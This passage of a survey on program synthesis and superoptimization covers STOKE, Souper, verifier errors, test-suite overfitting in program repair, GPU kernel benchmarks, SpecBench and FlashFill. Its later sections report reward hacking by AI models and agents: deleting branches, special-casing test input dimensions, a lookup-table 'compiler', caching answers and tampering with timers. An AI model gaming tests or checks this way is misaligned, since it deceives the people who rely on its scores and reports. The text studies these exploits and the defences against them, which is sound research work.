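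This rule also lets STOKE reject some programs without running every test. It draws the random number $p$ for step 5 before testing and works out the highest cost it would accept, $c(\text{old}) - \ln(p)/\beta$. If $p = 0.5$, for example, the new program's cost can be at most 6.9 higher than the old one's. STOKE adds up the cost test by test and stops as soon as the total exceeds the limit. On one benchmark, this nearly tripled the number of candidates it could consider.

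Step 6 is a variant of the previous section's counterexample loop in which a random search, rather than a solver, proposes programs. Schkufza and colleagues found that a few failed verifications were usually enough to produce a set of tests that reliably predicted success.

STOKE runs this search in two phases. The synthesis phase starts from random instructions and ignores speed, so that it can find correct programs unlike the original. The optimization phase starts from programs known to be correct and scores candidates on both correctness and speed. An early version without the synthesis phase rarely matched the best handwritten code. The best algorithm was often so different from the original that the search would have had to build the new algorithm alongside the old one, with the running time of both counted against it, before it could delete the old one.

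For a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library, gcc at -O3 produced code that combined four 64-bit multiplications. STOKE found a program that computed the whole product with a single hardware instruction. It was 16 lines shorter than gcc's, 1.6 times as fast, and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten code.

### When "return zero" is almost right

The proxy can mislead the search. One of STOKE's benchmarks was to round a number up to the next power of two. In binary, a power of two is a single 1 followed by zeros, so a program that always returns zero gets every bit right except one. Over 32 tests with 32-bit outputs, it gets only 32 of 1,024 bits wrong. The program scores very well even though it computes nothing and contains no part of a correct solution that further changes could build on.

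STOKE's synthesis phase failed on this benchmark and two others for which a simple but wrong program was only one bit away from the right answer. The optimization phase still found good replacements for all three because it started from the original code. Schkufza and colleagues concluded that they needed a better cost function.

The original measure compared each live register only with the same register in the reference program, so a program that computed the right value but left it in the wrong place got no credit. They had already fixed this by changing $\mathrm{reg}$ to look for the best match in any register of the same size and add a small penalty if it was the wrong one. For the OpenSSL routine, the method worked only with this change. By the time the search with the new measure had found a correct program, the search with the old one had done little better than random guessing.

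"Return zero" wasted search time, but STOKE would not have given it as an answer, because it fails the tests and the verifier would reject it too. The proxy only guides the search, so its designers can choose it for its speed and the partial credit it gives. The verifier makes the final decision, but it also uses some simplifications. It treats 64-bit multiplication as an unknown function that gives equal results for equal inputs. This can make it miss that two programs are equivalent, but won't make it accept a wrong one. It also assumes that programs refer to the stack, a region of temporary memory, only at fixed distances from its top.

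### Undefined behaviour

Programming languages don't define what every program does. In C, if adding two signed integers gives a result too large to store, the program has *undefined behaviour*, which means it may do anything. Compilers may assume that this overflow never happens, so they can replace the test `x + 1 > x` with "true". The two differ only when $x$ is the largest possible integer, and the addition then overflows.

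Equality of outputs is then too strict a standard, so compiler researchers use a one-way relation called *refinement*. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define it for LLVM by three rules, which must hold for every input:

- If the original program does something immediately undefined, such as dividing by zero, the replacement may do anything.
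- If the original returns *poison*, LLVM's marker for a result with no defined value, the replacement may return poison or any value, but it must not do anything immediately undefined.
- If the original returns an ordinary value, the replacement must return the same value.

These rules are easy to break by accident. Suppose a loop starts with a total of 0 and adds $x$ to it $n$ times. Replacing the loop with $x \times n$ is arithmetically correct but breaks the third rule. If $n$ is 0 and $x$ is poison, the loop never uses $x$ and returns 0, while the multiplication returns poison.

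Souper, a superoptimizer for LLVM by Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues (2017), in *A Synthesizing Superoptimizer*, builds such assumptions into its equivalence check. It takes a fragment $f$ of a program that computes an integer and proposes a cheaper fragment $g$. It looks first for a constant or an existing value that would do, then for a single instruction, and so on, using the CEGIS algorithm. To check a proposal, it passes this question to a solver:

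$$\exists x:\; A(x) \,\wedge\, f(x) \neq g(x).$$

If no such $x$ exists, the replacement is correct wherever $A$ holds. The condition $A$ states what Souper may assume about the inputs, and part of it comes from the surrounding code. Suppose $f$ tests whether $a$ equals $b$ and differs from $c$. Souper can't simplify $f$ in isolation. But if the program reaches $f$ only when $b < c$, then $a = b$ implies $a \neq c$, and Souper can drop the second test.

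The rest of $A$ excludes inputs that trigger undefined behaviour. Souper has the solver assume that no division by zero occurs, and it tracks poison through the fragment, taking into account branches that never use the poisoned value. Each exclusion makes the condition easier to meet, which allows more replacements.

Several programs in SPEC CINT 2006, a set of real programs that the industry uses to measure computer speed, misbehaved after Souper optimized them. Researchers already knew that some SPEC programs execute undefined behaviour, but ordinary compilers had usually translated those parts as the programmers expected. Souper looked for every optimization that the language rules allowed, including ones that changed what the programs did. When Sasnauskas and colleagues stopped Souper from exploiting undefined behaviour, the SPEC programs worked again.

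Souper's replacements were correct under the rules of the language, and the SPEC programs were wrong. But the users wanted programs that kept working as before. They had been relying on what existing compilers did with the reference program, which differed from what the language said it meant. Switching off the exploitation of inputs that the language leaves open added requirements to the specification for those inputs, but it also ruled out some optimizations.

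Sasnauskas and colleagues also used Souper to compile LLVM itself, and 92 of about 17,000 of LLVM's own tests then failed. Some tests gave wrong answers even when Souper was set not to exploit undefined behaviour. In every failure they inspected, LLVM had executed undefined behaviour, such as using storage it had never initialized. They believed this caused the failures but could not rule out a bug in Souper.

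Sasnauskas and colleagues also describe two ways in which Souper can break a program whose author made no mistake. LLVM's own optimizations sometimes introduce undefined behaviour into a correct program, usually without visible effect until Souper exploits it. The solver can also be wrong, and one program misbehaved because of a bug in Z3, a widely used solver, which its developers quickly fixed. The researchers checked hundreds of optimizations by hand and compared others with an independent tool, but still warned that Souper "may well harbor exciting bugs".

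### What the cost model leaves out

A user of a superoptimizer usually wants a faster or smaller program, so the cost function is also part of the specification. This function is nearly always an estimate, because timing every candidate would take too long. STOKE estimates a program's running time by adding up the times of its instructions. Its estimates agreed well with measured times, except for programs in which the processor could execute unusually many or few instructions in parallel. STOKE therefore times its best candidates before choosing one.

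Souper's estimate is harder to get right because it applies to LLVM's internal code, which LLVM then transforms further. When Sasnauskas and colleagues used Souper to compile Clang, LLVM's compiler for C and C++, they allowed it only to replace computed values with constants, which should never make the code worse. The resulting Clang was 4.4% smaller but 2% slower, and they didn't know why. Of the 12 SPEC programs, five became faster and seven slower.

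Seven of the SPEC programs also became larger because Souper's simplifications had changed some of LLVM's decisions about when to copy a function's body into the place that calls it. LLVM makes these decisions by rules of thumb. With the copying turned off, all 12 programs became smaller.

Cabrera Arteaga, Donde and colleagues had the same problem when they used Souper to shrink programs for web browsers (*Superoptimization of WebAssembly Bytecode*, 2020). In one program, Souper made four replacements that scored better by its own measure, but the final program grew from 875 instructions to 903. In another, it replaced an entire loop with 25,264, the number the loop computed, and cut the program from 45 instructions to 21. The median reduction across 12 programs was only 0.33%.

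These failures are mild, since anyone can count a program's instructions or time it, notice that it got worse, and keep the original. A wrong program that the checker accepts is more dangerous, because measuring its size or speed will not reveal the error.

### SILO and the deleted branches

Shypula and colleagues trained a neural network to act as a superoptimizer, and its outputs exposed errors in the checkers. They first trained it to imitate gcc's optimizations on the functions they had collected, then tried two ways of improving on gcc. One was REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the network after each attempt according to the attempt's score. The other was their own method, SILO (Self Imitation Learning for Optimization), in which the network proposes a new version of a function. If the version passes the checks and is more efficient than the best one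 so far, it replaces that one in the training data, and the network continues training on the updated data.

A version had to pass a set of test cases and two formal verifiers, both descended from the STOKE project. The verifiers checked loops for at most four iterations. Shypula and colleagues used two verifiers as well as tests because they had seen their networks exploit gaps in the tests and errors in the verifiers' models of x86 instructions. They also checked the reported successes on the test set by hand. The table gives the share of 3,129 test functions for which each network beat gcc -O3 on estimated running time.

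| Training | Accepted by tests and both verifiers | Also correct by human check |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating gcc only | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| REINFORCE | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| SILO | 8.3% | 5.9% |

SILO was by far the best of the three, but nearly three in ten of its apparent successes were wrong. The wrong programs most often had a branch deleted, meaning a piece of code that runs only under some condition. One function checked whether a line of an email consisted of a full stop followed by an end-of-line character. If it found the full stop, it jumped to code that examined the next character, and otherwise it returned 0. The network's version kept the comparison and the jump but deleted the code that examined the next character. It therefore returned 0 for every input, yet both verifiers reported it as equivalent to the original.

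The remaining jump had no effect, because it led to the very next line. Yet when Shypula and colleagues removed it, both verifiers correctly reported that the programs differed. The researchers suspected that the verifiers had trouble with the kinds of jumps that are common in real code. Random tests are also unlikely to catch this error. If the two characters are random bytes, the correct answer differs from 0 in only one of every 32,768 cases.

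The same trick got past both verifiers, so using two helped less than one might hope. A second verifier adds little protection against mistakes it shares with the first.

SILO's training method also made the errors spread. Once the verifiers accepted a wrong version, it entered the training data as the best known answer, and the network learned to produce more like it. Shypula and colleagues call these exploits generalizable, meaning that the network applied them to functions it had not seen in training. REINFORCE found no such exploit, but it also found few real optimizations, and fewer than SILO did. Fewer than one in a thousand of its attempts beat gcc, and throughout training it kept improving the same five or six functions in the validation set.

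SILO dates from 2021 and its network was tiny by today's standards, so its success rates are of historical interest. How it failed is still relevant, because nothing in the method rewarded deception. The network was trained to produce faster programs that passed the checks, and deleting code makes a program faster.

### Checkers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since tried several ways to make the checks that superoptimizers and related tools use to accept a program more trustworthy. Trivet, a system by Liao and colleagues, reduces the amount of software that has to be correct. To check a proposed LLVM optimization, a language model writes a proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks each step of a proof, then determines whether the proof is accepted.

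The kernel would also accept a correct proof of something else, so Trivet imposes further conditions. The model may not change the theorem statement or the definitions of the two programs, leave placeholders in the proof, or add axioms. To show that an optimization is wrong, the model supplies only specific input values, and a fixed procedure turns them into a proof.

Of 148 optimizations, Trivet proved all 74 valid ones and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. It couldn't settle the remaining one, a version of the loop that became $x \times n$. Alive2, the leading solver-based checker for LLVM, proved 20 of the 30 valid optimizations that had no loops and a fixed number size, and ran out of time on the other ten. Trivet so far handles only integer instructions and a few simple kinds of loop. Its proofs also rely on a description in Lean of what each LLVM instruction does. If that description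 is wrong, the kernel will accept proofs that may not hold for LLVM's actual behavior, much as SILO's verifiers relied on faulty models of x86 when they accepted programs.

ODeSSy has a safeguard against one error of this kind. To show that a safety check can never fail, it gives the solver a description of every state in which the program can reach the check, and adds the condition that the check fails. If no state satisfies both, ODeSSy can delete the check. But a bug in ODeSSy could make the description contradict itself, so that no state satisfies it and the solver "proves" any check unnecessary. In its debug mode, ODeSSy repeats each query that had no solution, this time without the failure condition. If there is still no solution, the proof was empty and ODeSSy keeps the check. To save time, ordinary builds run this test only for the run-time conditions on loops.

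ODeSSy also puts less pressure on its solver than a superoptimizer does, because it doesn't search for programs. It submits one main question for each safety check, or 5,056 questions across 17 benchmarks, and cannot search for a version of the question that the solver gets wrong. This restricts it to one kind of optimization, but on the compression library zlib it removed 62 checks in under six minutes, while Souper removed 7 in about 40 minutes. Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha point out that Souper was not designed for this task.

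Other recent systems accept weaker evidence. *How well does graph superoptimization transfer* (2026) describes an optimizer for the large graphs of operations that make up neural networks. Its formal verifier can miss a valid optimization if its list of mathematical rules lacks the one that justifies it. The alternative is to compare numerical fingerprints of the original and optimized graphs, which needs no special rule for each optimization but doesn't prove that the graphs are equivalent.

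*SuperCoder* (2025) checks correctness with tests alone. It uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to improve on gcc -O3, rewarding programs that pass the tests and run faster. Training raised the share of programs that passed from 61.4% to 95.0%, and the average speedup from 1.10 to 1.46 times. The tests covered 96.2% of the lines of code and 87.3% of the branches, which is good by ordinary standards but leaves about one branch in eight untested. A program that deleted such a branch, as SILO's did, would still pass every test, and could run slightly faster by skipping the comparison that leads to it.

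## When a test suite is the specification

SuperCoder relied on tests, but it had the original program to supply the right output for any new test. Most programming work has no such program. When someone reports a bug or asks for a new feature, a machine can check the new code only against a suite of tests, each pairing an input with the expected output. A search that accepts any program that passes the suite is like the counterexample loop without its verifier. The set of inputs $E$ never grows, the search returns some member of $S_E$, and nothing looks for an input on which that program fails.

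### Program repair

Researchers in automated program repair learned early that using a test suite as the specification can cause problems. A repair tool receives a buggy program, at least one test that fails because of the bug, and other tests that pass. It edits the program until every test passes. GenProg, the best-known early tool, deletes statements, copies in others from elsewhere in the program, and breeds new versions from those that pass the most tests. Its developers, Le Goues and colleagues, reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in open-source C programs.

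In 2015 Qi and colleagues re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE. They corrected errors in the test set-up, then checked whether the patches that still passed really fixed the bugs. The table gives their counts, as reported in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016). RSRepair's developers had tried it on only some of the 105 bugs.

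| Tool | Bugs with a correct patch | Bugs with a patch that passes the tests but is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 2 | 16 |
| RSRepair | 2 | 8 |
| AE | 3 | 24 |

Most of the passing patches, including every correct one, amounted to a single change that deleted functionality. Qi and colleagues therefore built Kali, which can only remove functionality. It produced at least as many correct patches as the three more elaborate tools, according to the summary in *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019).

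Deletion so often makes a failing test pass because the test usually runs code that does something wrong, and deleting that code stops the error. Suppose a program crashes when it saves a file with an unusual name. Deleting the command that saves the file stops the crash, and the other tests will still pass unless one of them opens a saved file. Occasionally deletion is the right repair, though a good deletion and a bad one can get the same test results. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) describes a bug in PHP's function for comparing parts of strings, where Kali's patch was equivalent to the developers' fix, which removed a whole `if` statement.

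Smith and colleagues, also in 2015, measured the problem using *held-out tests*, which are not used in the search. They ran GenProg and RSRepair on 998 bugs in small student programs with one test suite, then judged the patches with another. A patch that passes the first suite but fails the second has *overfitted* to the first. The overfitted patches often broke features that the first suite had barely tested. Suites that covered more of the program led to better patches.

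Overfitting gets worse as the space of possible programs grows. In *Overfitting in Synthesis* (2019), Padhi and colleagues showed this for the counterexample loop by giving existing synthesizers the same problems with increasingly expressive grammars, the rules that determine which programs a synthesizer may build. Performance fell as the grammars grew, even though each larger grammar contained every solution the smaller one had. This was partly because there was more to search, and partly because the loop needed more counterexamples to eliminate the extra programs that fitted the examples by coincidence. They also proved that some trade-off between expressiveness and performance is unavoidable. In their setting a verifier eventually rejects every overfitted program, so overfitting only slows synthesis down. A repair tool has no verifier, so it may return the first coincidental fit as its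 patch.

Language models can write almost any program, but they have also learned a lot about what programmers usually want, which should make coincidental fits less likely. Evidence since 2025 suggests that this knowledge helps but doesn't solve the problem, partly because a model can also infer what the tests are likely to miss.

### GPU kernels

Much of this evidence comes from *GPU kernels*, the low-level programs that carry out a neural network's operations on a graphics processor. Kernels suit automatic search because they can be checked against a reference program, usually written with the machine-learning library PyTorch, and scored by how fast they run. But the evaluator compares a kernel with its reference on only a few random inputs, so in practice the specification is a test suite.

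In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels. The company reported speedups of 10 to 100 times, but outside users soon found that some of the results were wrong. Sakana publicly acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. The company apologized and said it would revise its paper.

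KernelBench, the usual benchmark for this work, has 250 problems: 100 single operations, 100 chains of operations and 50 complete networks. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, asked seven leading models for five kernels per problem and kept the fastest one that passed. Under the standard rules, GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. Under corrected rules the figure was 0.88, which means they were slower than the library they were supposed to beat. The other six models did worse. (These averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few huge speedups.)

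Most of the drop came from how KernelBench timed PyTorch, not from wrong answers. Recent NVIDIA processors have special circuits for multiplying matrices. PyTorch will use them for ordinary 32-bit numbers if the programmer changes one setting with a line of code, and the loss of accuracy is negligible for most neural networks. KernelBench timed PyTorch with this setting off, so a kernel that used the circuits seemed a great improvement, although any PyTorch user could get the same speed by turning the setting on. On chains of operations, turning it on for PyTorch reduced GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88. The specification gap was in the cost function, as it was for the superoptimizers whose estimates of speed were wrong.

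The rest of the drop came from kernels that failed on new inputs. The standard tests use random numbers between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues ran each kernel on those inputs and on three copies of them, multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. On single operations, the extra inputs reduced GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the fairer timing then reduced it to 0.90. On chains of operations, the extra inputs lowered the average only from 0.88 to 0.85.

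Counting the affected problems instead of measuring speed gives a similar result. On 53 of the 250 problems, the fairer timing alone at least halved some model's speedup. On 29 others, 26 of them single-operation problems, the new inputs alone exposed a wrong kernel from at least one model. Both corrections mattered on another six.

The most extreme kernel was GPT-5.5's version of ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves all others unchanged. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the right output was always identical to the input. If an input had the exact dimensions of the test, 4,096 by 393,216, the kernel returned it unchanged. Otherwise, it ran a proper ReLU. The kernel scored a speedup of 374 times, the highest in the benchmark, but failed when Zhang and colleagues made the inputs negative.

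The kernel handles inputs with other dimensions correctly, so testing it on them would not have exposed the shortcut. A held-out test catches a shortcut only if it differs from the visible tests in the property the shortcut depends on. Zhang and colleagues kept the dimensions fixed because good kernels are often written for particular dimensions to run faster. They consider the ReLU kernel's shortcut deliberate, since its check matched the test exactly and the kernel included correct code for every other case. The model could write that check without guessing, because the standard prompt contains the code that generates the test inputs.

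Some very high scores came from correct answers. In three problems, the chain of operations always produces zero. GPT-5.5 detected this and wrote kernels that just return zeros, with speedups of 71, 34 and 235 times. Neither a hidden test nor a perfect verifier would reject these kernels, because they are equivalent to the reference programs. The benchmark was supposed to measure skill at writing kernels, but these problems didn't require any. Zhang and colleagues removed them before calculating their averages.

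The figure of 0.88 is not a limit on what models can do, since GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 on chains of operations with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the special circuits by default. Newer models also do better when they can revise their work. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Sol revise its kernels over 50 rounds for each of 50 KernelBench problems. The kernels were on average 2.16 times as fast as PyTorch, or 2.34 times when the agent kept a short digest of every earlier attempt and could reopen the full record.

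To avoid inflated scores, Tam and colleagues excluded the three problems that always give zero and eight others that algebra makes much easier, prohibited kernels from lowering numerical precision, and scanned the code for known tricks. However, their rule against exploiting particular input values was an instruction in the prompt, which they do not count as enforcement, so the average could still include some shortcuts like the ReLU kernel.

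### Larger programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that are too long for an expert to read. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written description and a visible test suite, averaging 59 tests, that checks each feature separately. A held-out suite, averaging 93 tests, checks combinations of the same features. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables, group rows and filter groups in separate queries, while a held-out test does all three in one query.

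The description says that users will combine features, and for each task a reference program passes both suites. The held-out tests therefore require nothing that the agent wasn't told about. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the gap

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}},$$

where each $s$ is the fraction of that suite's tests that the program passes.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever model they used. The gaps grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length predicts the gap only roughly, with an $R^2$ of 0.21. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of ways features can interact grows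 much faster than the number of tests for single features.

The clearest case of cheating was on a task to write a C compiler. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" only looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

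Codex had already written a real compiler of 7,900 lines in the same run. It passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that managed Codex's attempts kept whichever version had the best visible score, so it chose the table. A search that had stopped earlier would have returned a better program.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table.

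Human supervision does not necessarily prevent such gaps. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. Its developers had used a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs, and the compiler passed them all. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. In nearly all the failures, the compiler accepted a program it should have rejected, such as one that called a function with too many arguments. The suite its developers used contained only valid programs, so the compiler could pass it without ever rejecting a program.

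### What a held-out gap measures

Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, but a gap alone doesn't show that the agent meant to game the tests. The agent that wrote the database with the disconnected features may have tried to build what the description asked for and fallen short. Some of the kernels that failed on altered inputs did so because of honest mistakes. GPT-5.5 wrote one that calculated a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, a textbook error that is harmless for inputs between 0 and 1 and serious for larger ones. A small gap can also be misleading, since a program that fails both suites has a gap of zero.

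For some purposes the cause doesn't matter. NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood or broke a rule. This definition is sensible for judging whether to trust a benchmark score, but less helpful for predicting what a model will do elsewhere, because an agent that makes mistakes and an agent that looks for loopholes need different remedies.

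The distinction may also explain two findings that seem to conflict. In SpecBench, models with higher scores on a test of general knowledge had smaller gaps. But NIST cites work by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who built impossible versions of common benchmarks, on which a model can succeed only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more on these. A plausible explanation is that SpecBench's gap consists mostly of failures to make features work together, which better models have fewer of, whereas more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat when a task is impossible.

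Training can reinforce this behavior. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to write kernels, but a small model often copied the reference program instead. They note that if every legitimate attempt at a problem fails, only the hacks earn a positive reward, so training strongly reinforces them. They switched to a more capable model, which hacked less blatantly by writing kernels for the simple parts of a task and leaving the computationally intensive parts to PyTorch.

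The highest published rates of reward hacking use a broader definition. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier version of SpecBench, let agents repeatedly revise their code on 43 kernel tasks and 10 problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming contests. For kernels, the visible score was the speedup of the kernel alone, and the real score was the speedup in training whole neural networks that used it. The visible score improved but the real score did not in 73.8% of the kernel optimizations and 46.8% of the contest optimizations.

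On the kernel tasks, the share with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. This fits the argument that stronger search makes a specification gap matter more. But a correct, faster kernel also counts as a hack here if it accounts for too little of the training time to speed up training as a whole. In that case, the agent may have done what it was asked, and the person who chose the score made the mistake.

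Average speeds can also mislead, because a failed kernel drops out of the average. When Zhang and colleagues made the limit on rounding errors ten times stricter, GPT-5.5's average on single operations rose from 0.90 to 1.25, even though the kernels were the same. The stricter check had removed many slow kernels, including correct ones that merely added numbers in a different order from PyTorch.

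### Which remedies work

**Hidden tests and varied inputs** have the best evidence behind them. They exposed the ReLU kernel and the compiler that was really a table, and Zhang and colleagues could apply them to existing kernels without rerunning the models. To find hacks that the new tests missed, they had two language models review the 453 kernels that passed and still beat PyTorch. They then manually checked the kernels that both models had flagged and counted four as hacks.

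One of the four averaged about a billion random terms, many of them wrong, but with so many terms the average came out almost the same. Multiplying the inputs by a constant could not reveal the errors, because the inputs remained random.

Hidden tests also have to stay hidden, or they become part of the visible suite. Zhang and colleagues gave the models no feedback on any of their five attempts. They warn that a model which learns which hidden tests it failed could adjust its output to pass them without fixing the fault.

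Adding tests to the visible suite is less reliable. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suites and left the held-out suites unchanged. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely moved on several other tasks. They suggest that more tests help when an agent could do the work but had no incentive to, and may not help when the work is too hard for it.

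Isolating the evaluation removes some exploits. For example, the reference program may leave its answer in the processor's memory. If a kernel is then given that memory, it can pass without writing a complete answer. Tam and colleagues keep the reference output in memory until the comparison is finished, so the kernel cannot be given the same memory. This closes one loophole regardless of how capable the model is, but does not close others.

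Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) present *SOL-ExecBench*, an NVIDIA benchmark with 235 kernel problems. When they ran their own optimizing agents on it, they flagged 14.5% of submissions for reward hacking. Some submissions hid work from the timer, some stored an answer during the correctness check and reused it during the timed runs, and some tampered with the timing functions. The defences include separate processes, fresh copies of the inputs, repeated checks on random data and a test for altered timing functions. Lin and colleagues still have a person review any kernel they adopt as a baseline, because new exploits keep appearing.

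Their most distinctive check is a lower limit on each kernel's running time, calculated from the arithmetic it must do, the data it must move, and the processor's maximum speeds. They investigate any kernel that beats the limit. For example, the ReLU kernel's input holds 1.6 billion numbers. Reading them and writing the results moves about 13 gigabytes, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the processor that Zhang and colleagues used. A kernel that returns its input moves almost no data and finishes much sooner.

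This check works even if nobody has guessed the shortcut in advance. However, it cannot catch a wrong kernel that stays within the limit, and it may flag a legitimate one that saves work because of particular values in the data.

**Rules about the code** are easy to enforce, but also easy to satisfy without writing a kernel that does the computation. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) gave no reward unless the program could reach at least one custom kernel. Some of the hacks they observed satisfy this rule, including one in which PyTorch does all the computation and a custom kernel only copies the result. They therefore added a language model as a judge. Baronio and colleagues instead made their rule stricter, giving no reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators.

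**Model judges** can recognize a hack that no test anticipated, but the review of the 453 kernels shows how unreliable they are. Between them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 48 kernels, but they agreed on only six, two of which turned out to be legitimate.

Zhang and colleagues count a third kernel as a hack, but that is debatable. It multiplies the numbers in a row one after another, recording each product, and stops when the product is exactly zero, leaving zeros for the rest of the row. The result is correct unless an infinite or undefined value appears later in the row. Claude said that the kernel would also fail on rows whose product never reaches zero, but it processes those rows to the end.

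Eight kernels that only Claude flagged did use incorrect algebra, with errors small enough to pass every test. Requiring both judges to agree therefore let some wrong kernels through. As with SILO's two verifiers, a second checker helps less than it seems to, though here the reason was that the judges missed different errors.

**Self-critique** has the weakest support. In the earlier version of SpecBench, agents sometimes stopped to check their own work for reward hacking, and any warning went into later prompts. The table shows how often a visible gain came without a real one.

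| When the agent reviewed its work | Kernel tasks | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps coincided with a 17-point drop in hacking on the kernel tasks, but reviewing 10% or 20% had no apparent effect. A real effect would probably appear at all three rates, so chance may account for much of the difference. Reviewing each new best score had the largest effect on both sets of tasks, but in opposite directions. The critique never changed the score that the agent was trying to raise.

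**Withholding information** about the tests is a simpler option. Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and dimensions from the prompt and had the models write new kernels for the four hacks the researchers had confirmed. None of the hacks still worked. The test was small, though, and a kernel written without knowing its dimensions is usually slower.

The most surprising reduction in hacking came from a system not designed to reduce it. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent repeatedly rewrite the code of a second agent, which tried to improve programs. The underlying language model stayed the same. The system kept a rewrite only if the second agent's programs did better on data the second agent had never seen. It accepted seven rewrites in eight days.

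The researchers then tested the agents on kernels, which had played no part in the selection. They used the same definition of hacking as the earlier version of SpecBench. The original agent hacked in 55% of 38 cases, an agent from the middle of the run in 39%, and the final one in 32%. The company's own agent, which people had developed over two years, also hacked in 39%. The fall from 55% to 32% is a difference of nine cases, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

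Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites were responsible. They never selected directly for less hacking, but choosing agents by their results on unseen data penalizes an agent whose programs score well only on visible data. The final agent's prompts also included a reminder that a private test would decide the model's score. Another safeguard, meant to avoid choosing programs that scored high by luck, never changed which program was chosen.

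The final agent also included code that stopped one task's hidden scoring program from crashing on every test case whenever a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired a broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the crashes presumably lowered the agent's grade, so optimizing for the grade alone would also have favored this repair.

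## Choosing among programs that fit the examples

The agents that wrote databases and compilers had dozens of tests to satisfy, but in *programming by example*, a user, such as someone tidying a column of names in a spreadsheet, types only one or two examples and expects the right program back. The set of programs that fit those examples, $S_E$, is enormous, and nobody writes hidden tests for a spreadsheet. The synthesizer has to guess which of these programs the user wants, so it needs information besides the examples.

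### FlashFill

The Excel feature FlashFill grew out of a study of online help forums. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) reports that people who asked for help there mostly explained what they wanted by giving examples. One user needed to extract numbers such as 865-000-0000 from long lines of text. An expert wrote a program that took the 12 characters after the first "]", but some lines had no "]". The next program found the first hyphen and took three characters to its left and eight to its right, but it failed on a line containing GEDA-MARY. The third looked for the pattern ???-???-????, where each question mark stands for any character, and the user was satisfied.

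The expert could also have required digits in place of the question marks, or required the first three characters to be 865. The resulting programs differ in general, but Gulwani points out that they may give the same outputs on every line in the user's spreadsheet. The user would then accept any of them. An ambiguity does harm only if the programs give different outputs on an input the user has.

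FlashFill automates the expert's job. It responds in less than a tenth of a second on average and typically needs one to four rounds of examples. The programs it generates build the output by joining pieces, each a fixed string or a substring of the input. They can also contain loops and handle different input formats separately. A program finds each end of a substring by counting characters or by matching the text on either side of that position. To extract "3.6 OZ" from "CAMP DRY DBL NDL 3.6 OZ", for example, the program takes everything from the first number to the end of the line.

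Gulwani left some common features out of the language, such as patterns that allow a choice between alternatives, because they would have made listing the matching patterns too slow. A small language covers fewer tasks, but it also contains fewer unwanted programs. For example, the incomplete specification of the maximum was safer when the language had no plus sign.

Even in this language, far too many programs fit the examples to list them all. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) describes a user who wanted "Mr." in front of every name in a column and gave one example, which turned "Roger" into "Mr. Roger". FlashFill finds more than a thousand ways to produce the "r" in "Mr." from the input, since "Roger" begins and ends with that letter, and more than ten thousand ways to extract "Roger". Each way of producing the "r" can be combined with each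 way of extracting the name, which gives more than ten million programs.

FlashFill stores the combinations by keeping the two lists of expressions separate. Lists of 1,000 and 10,000 expressions take up 11,000 entries but represent all 10 million combinations.

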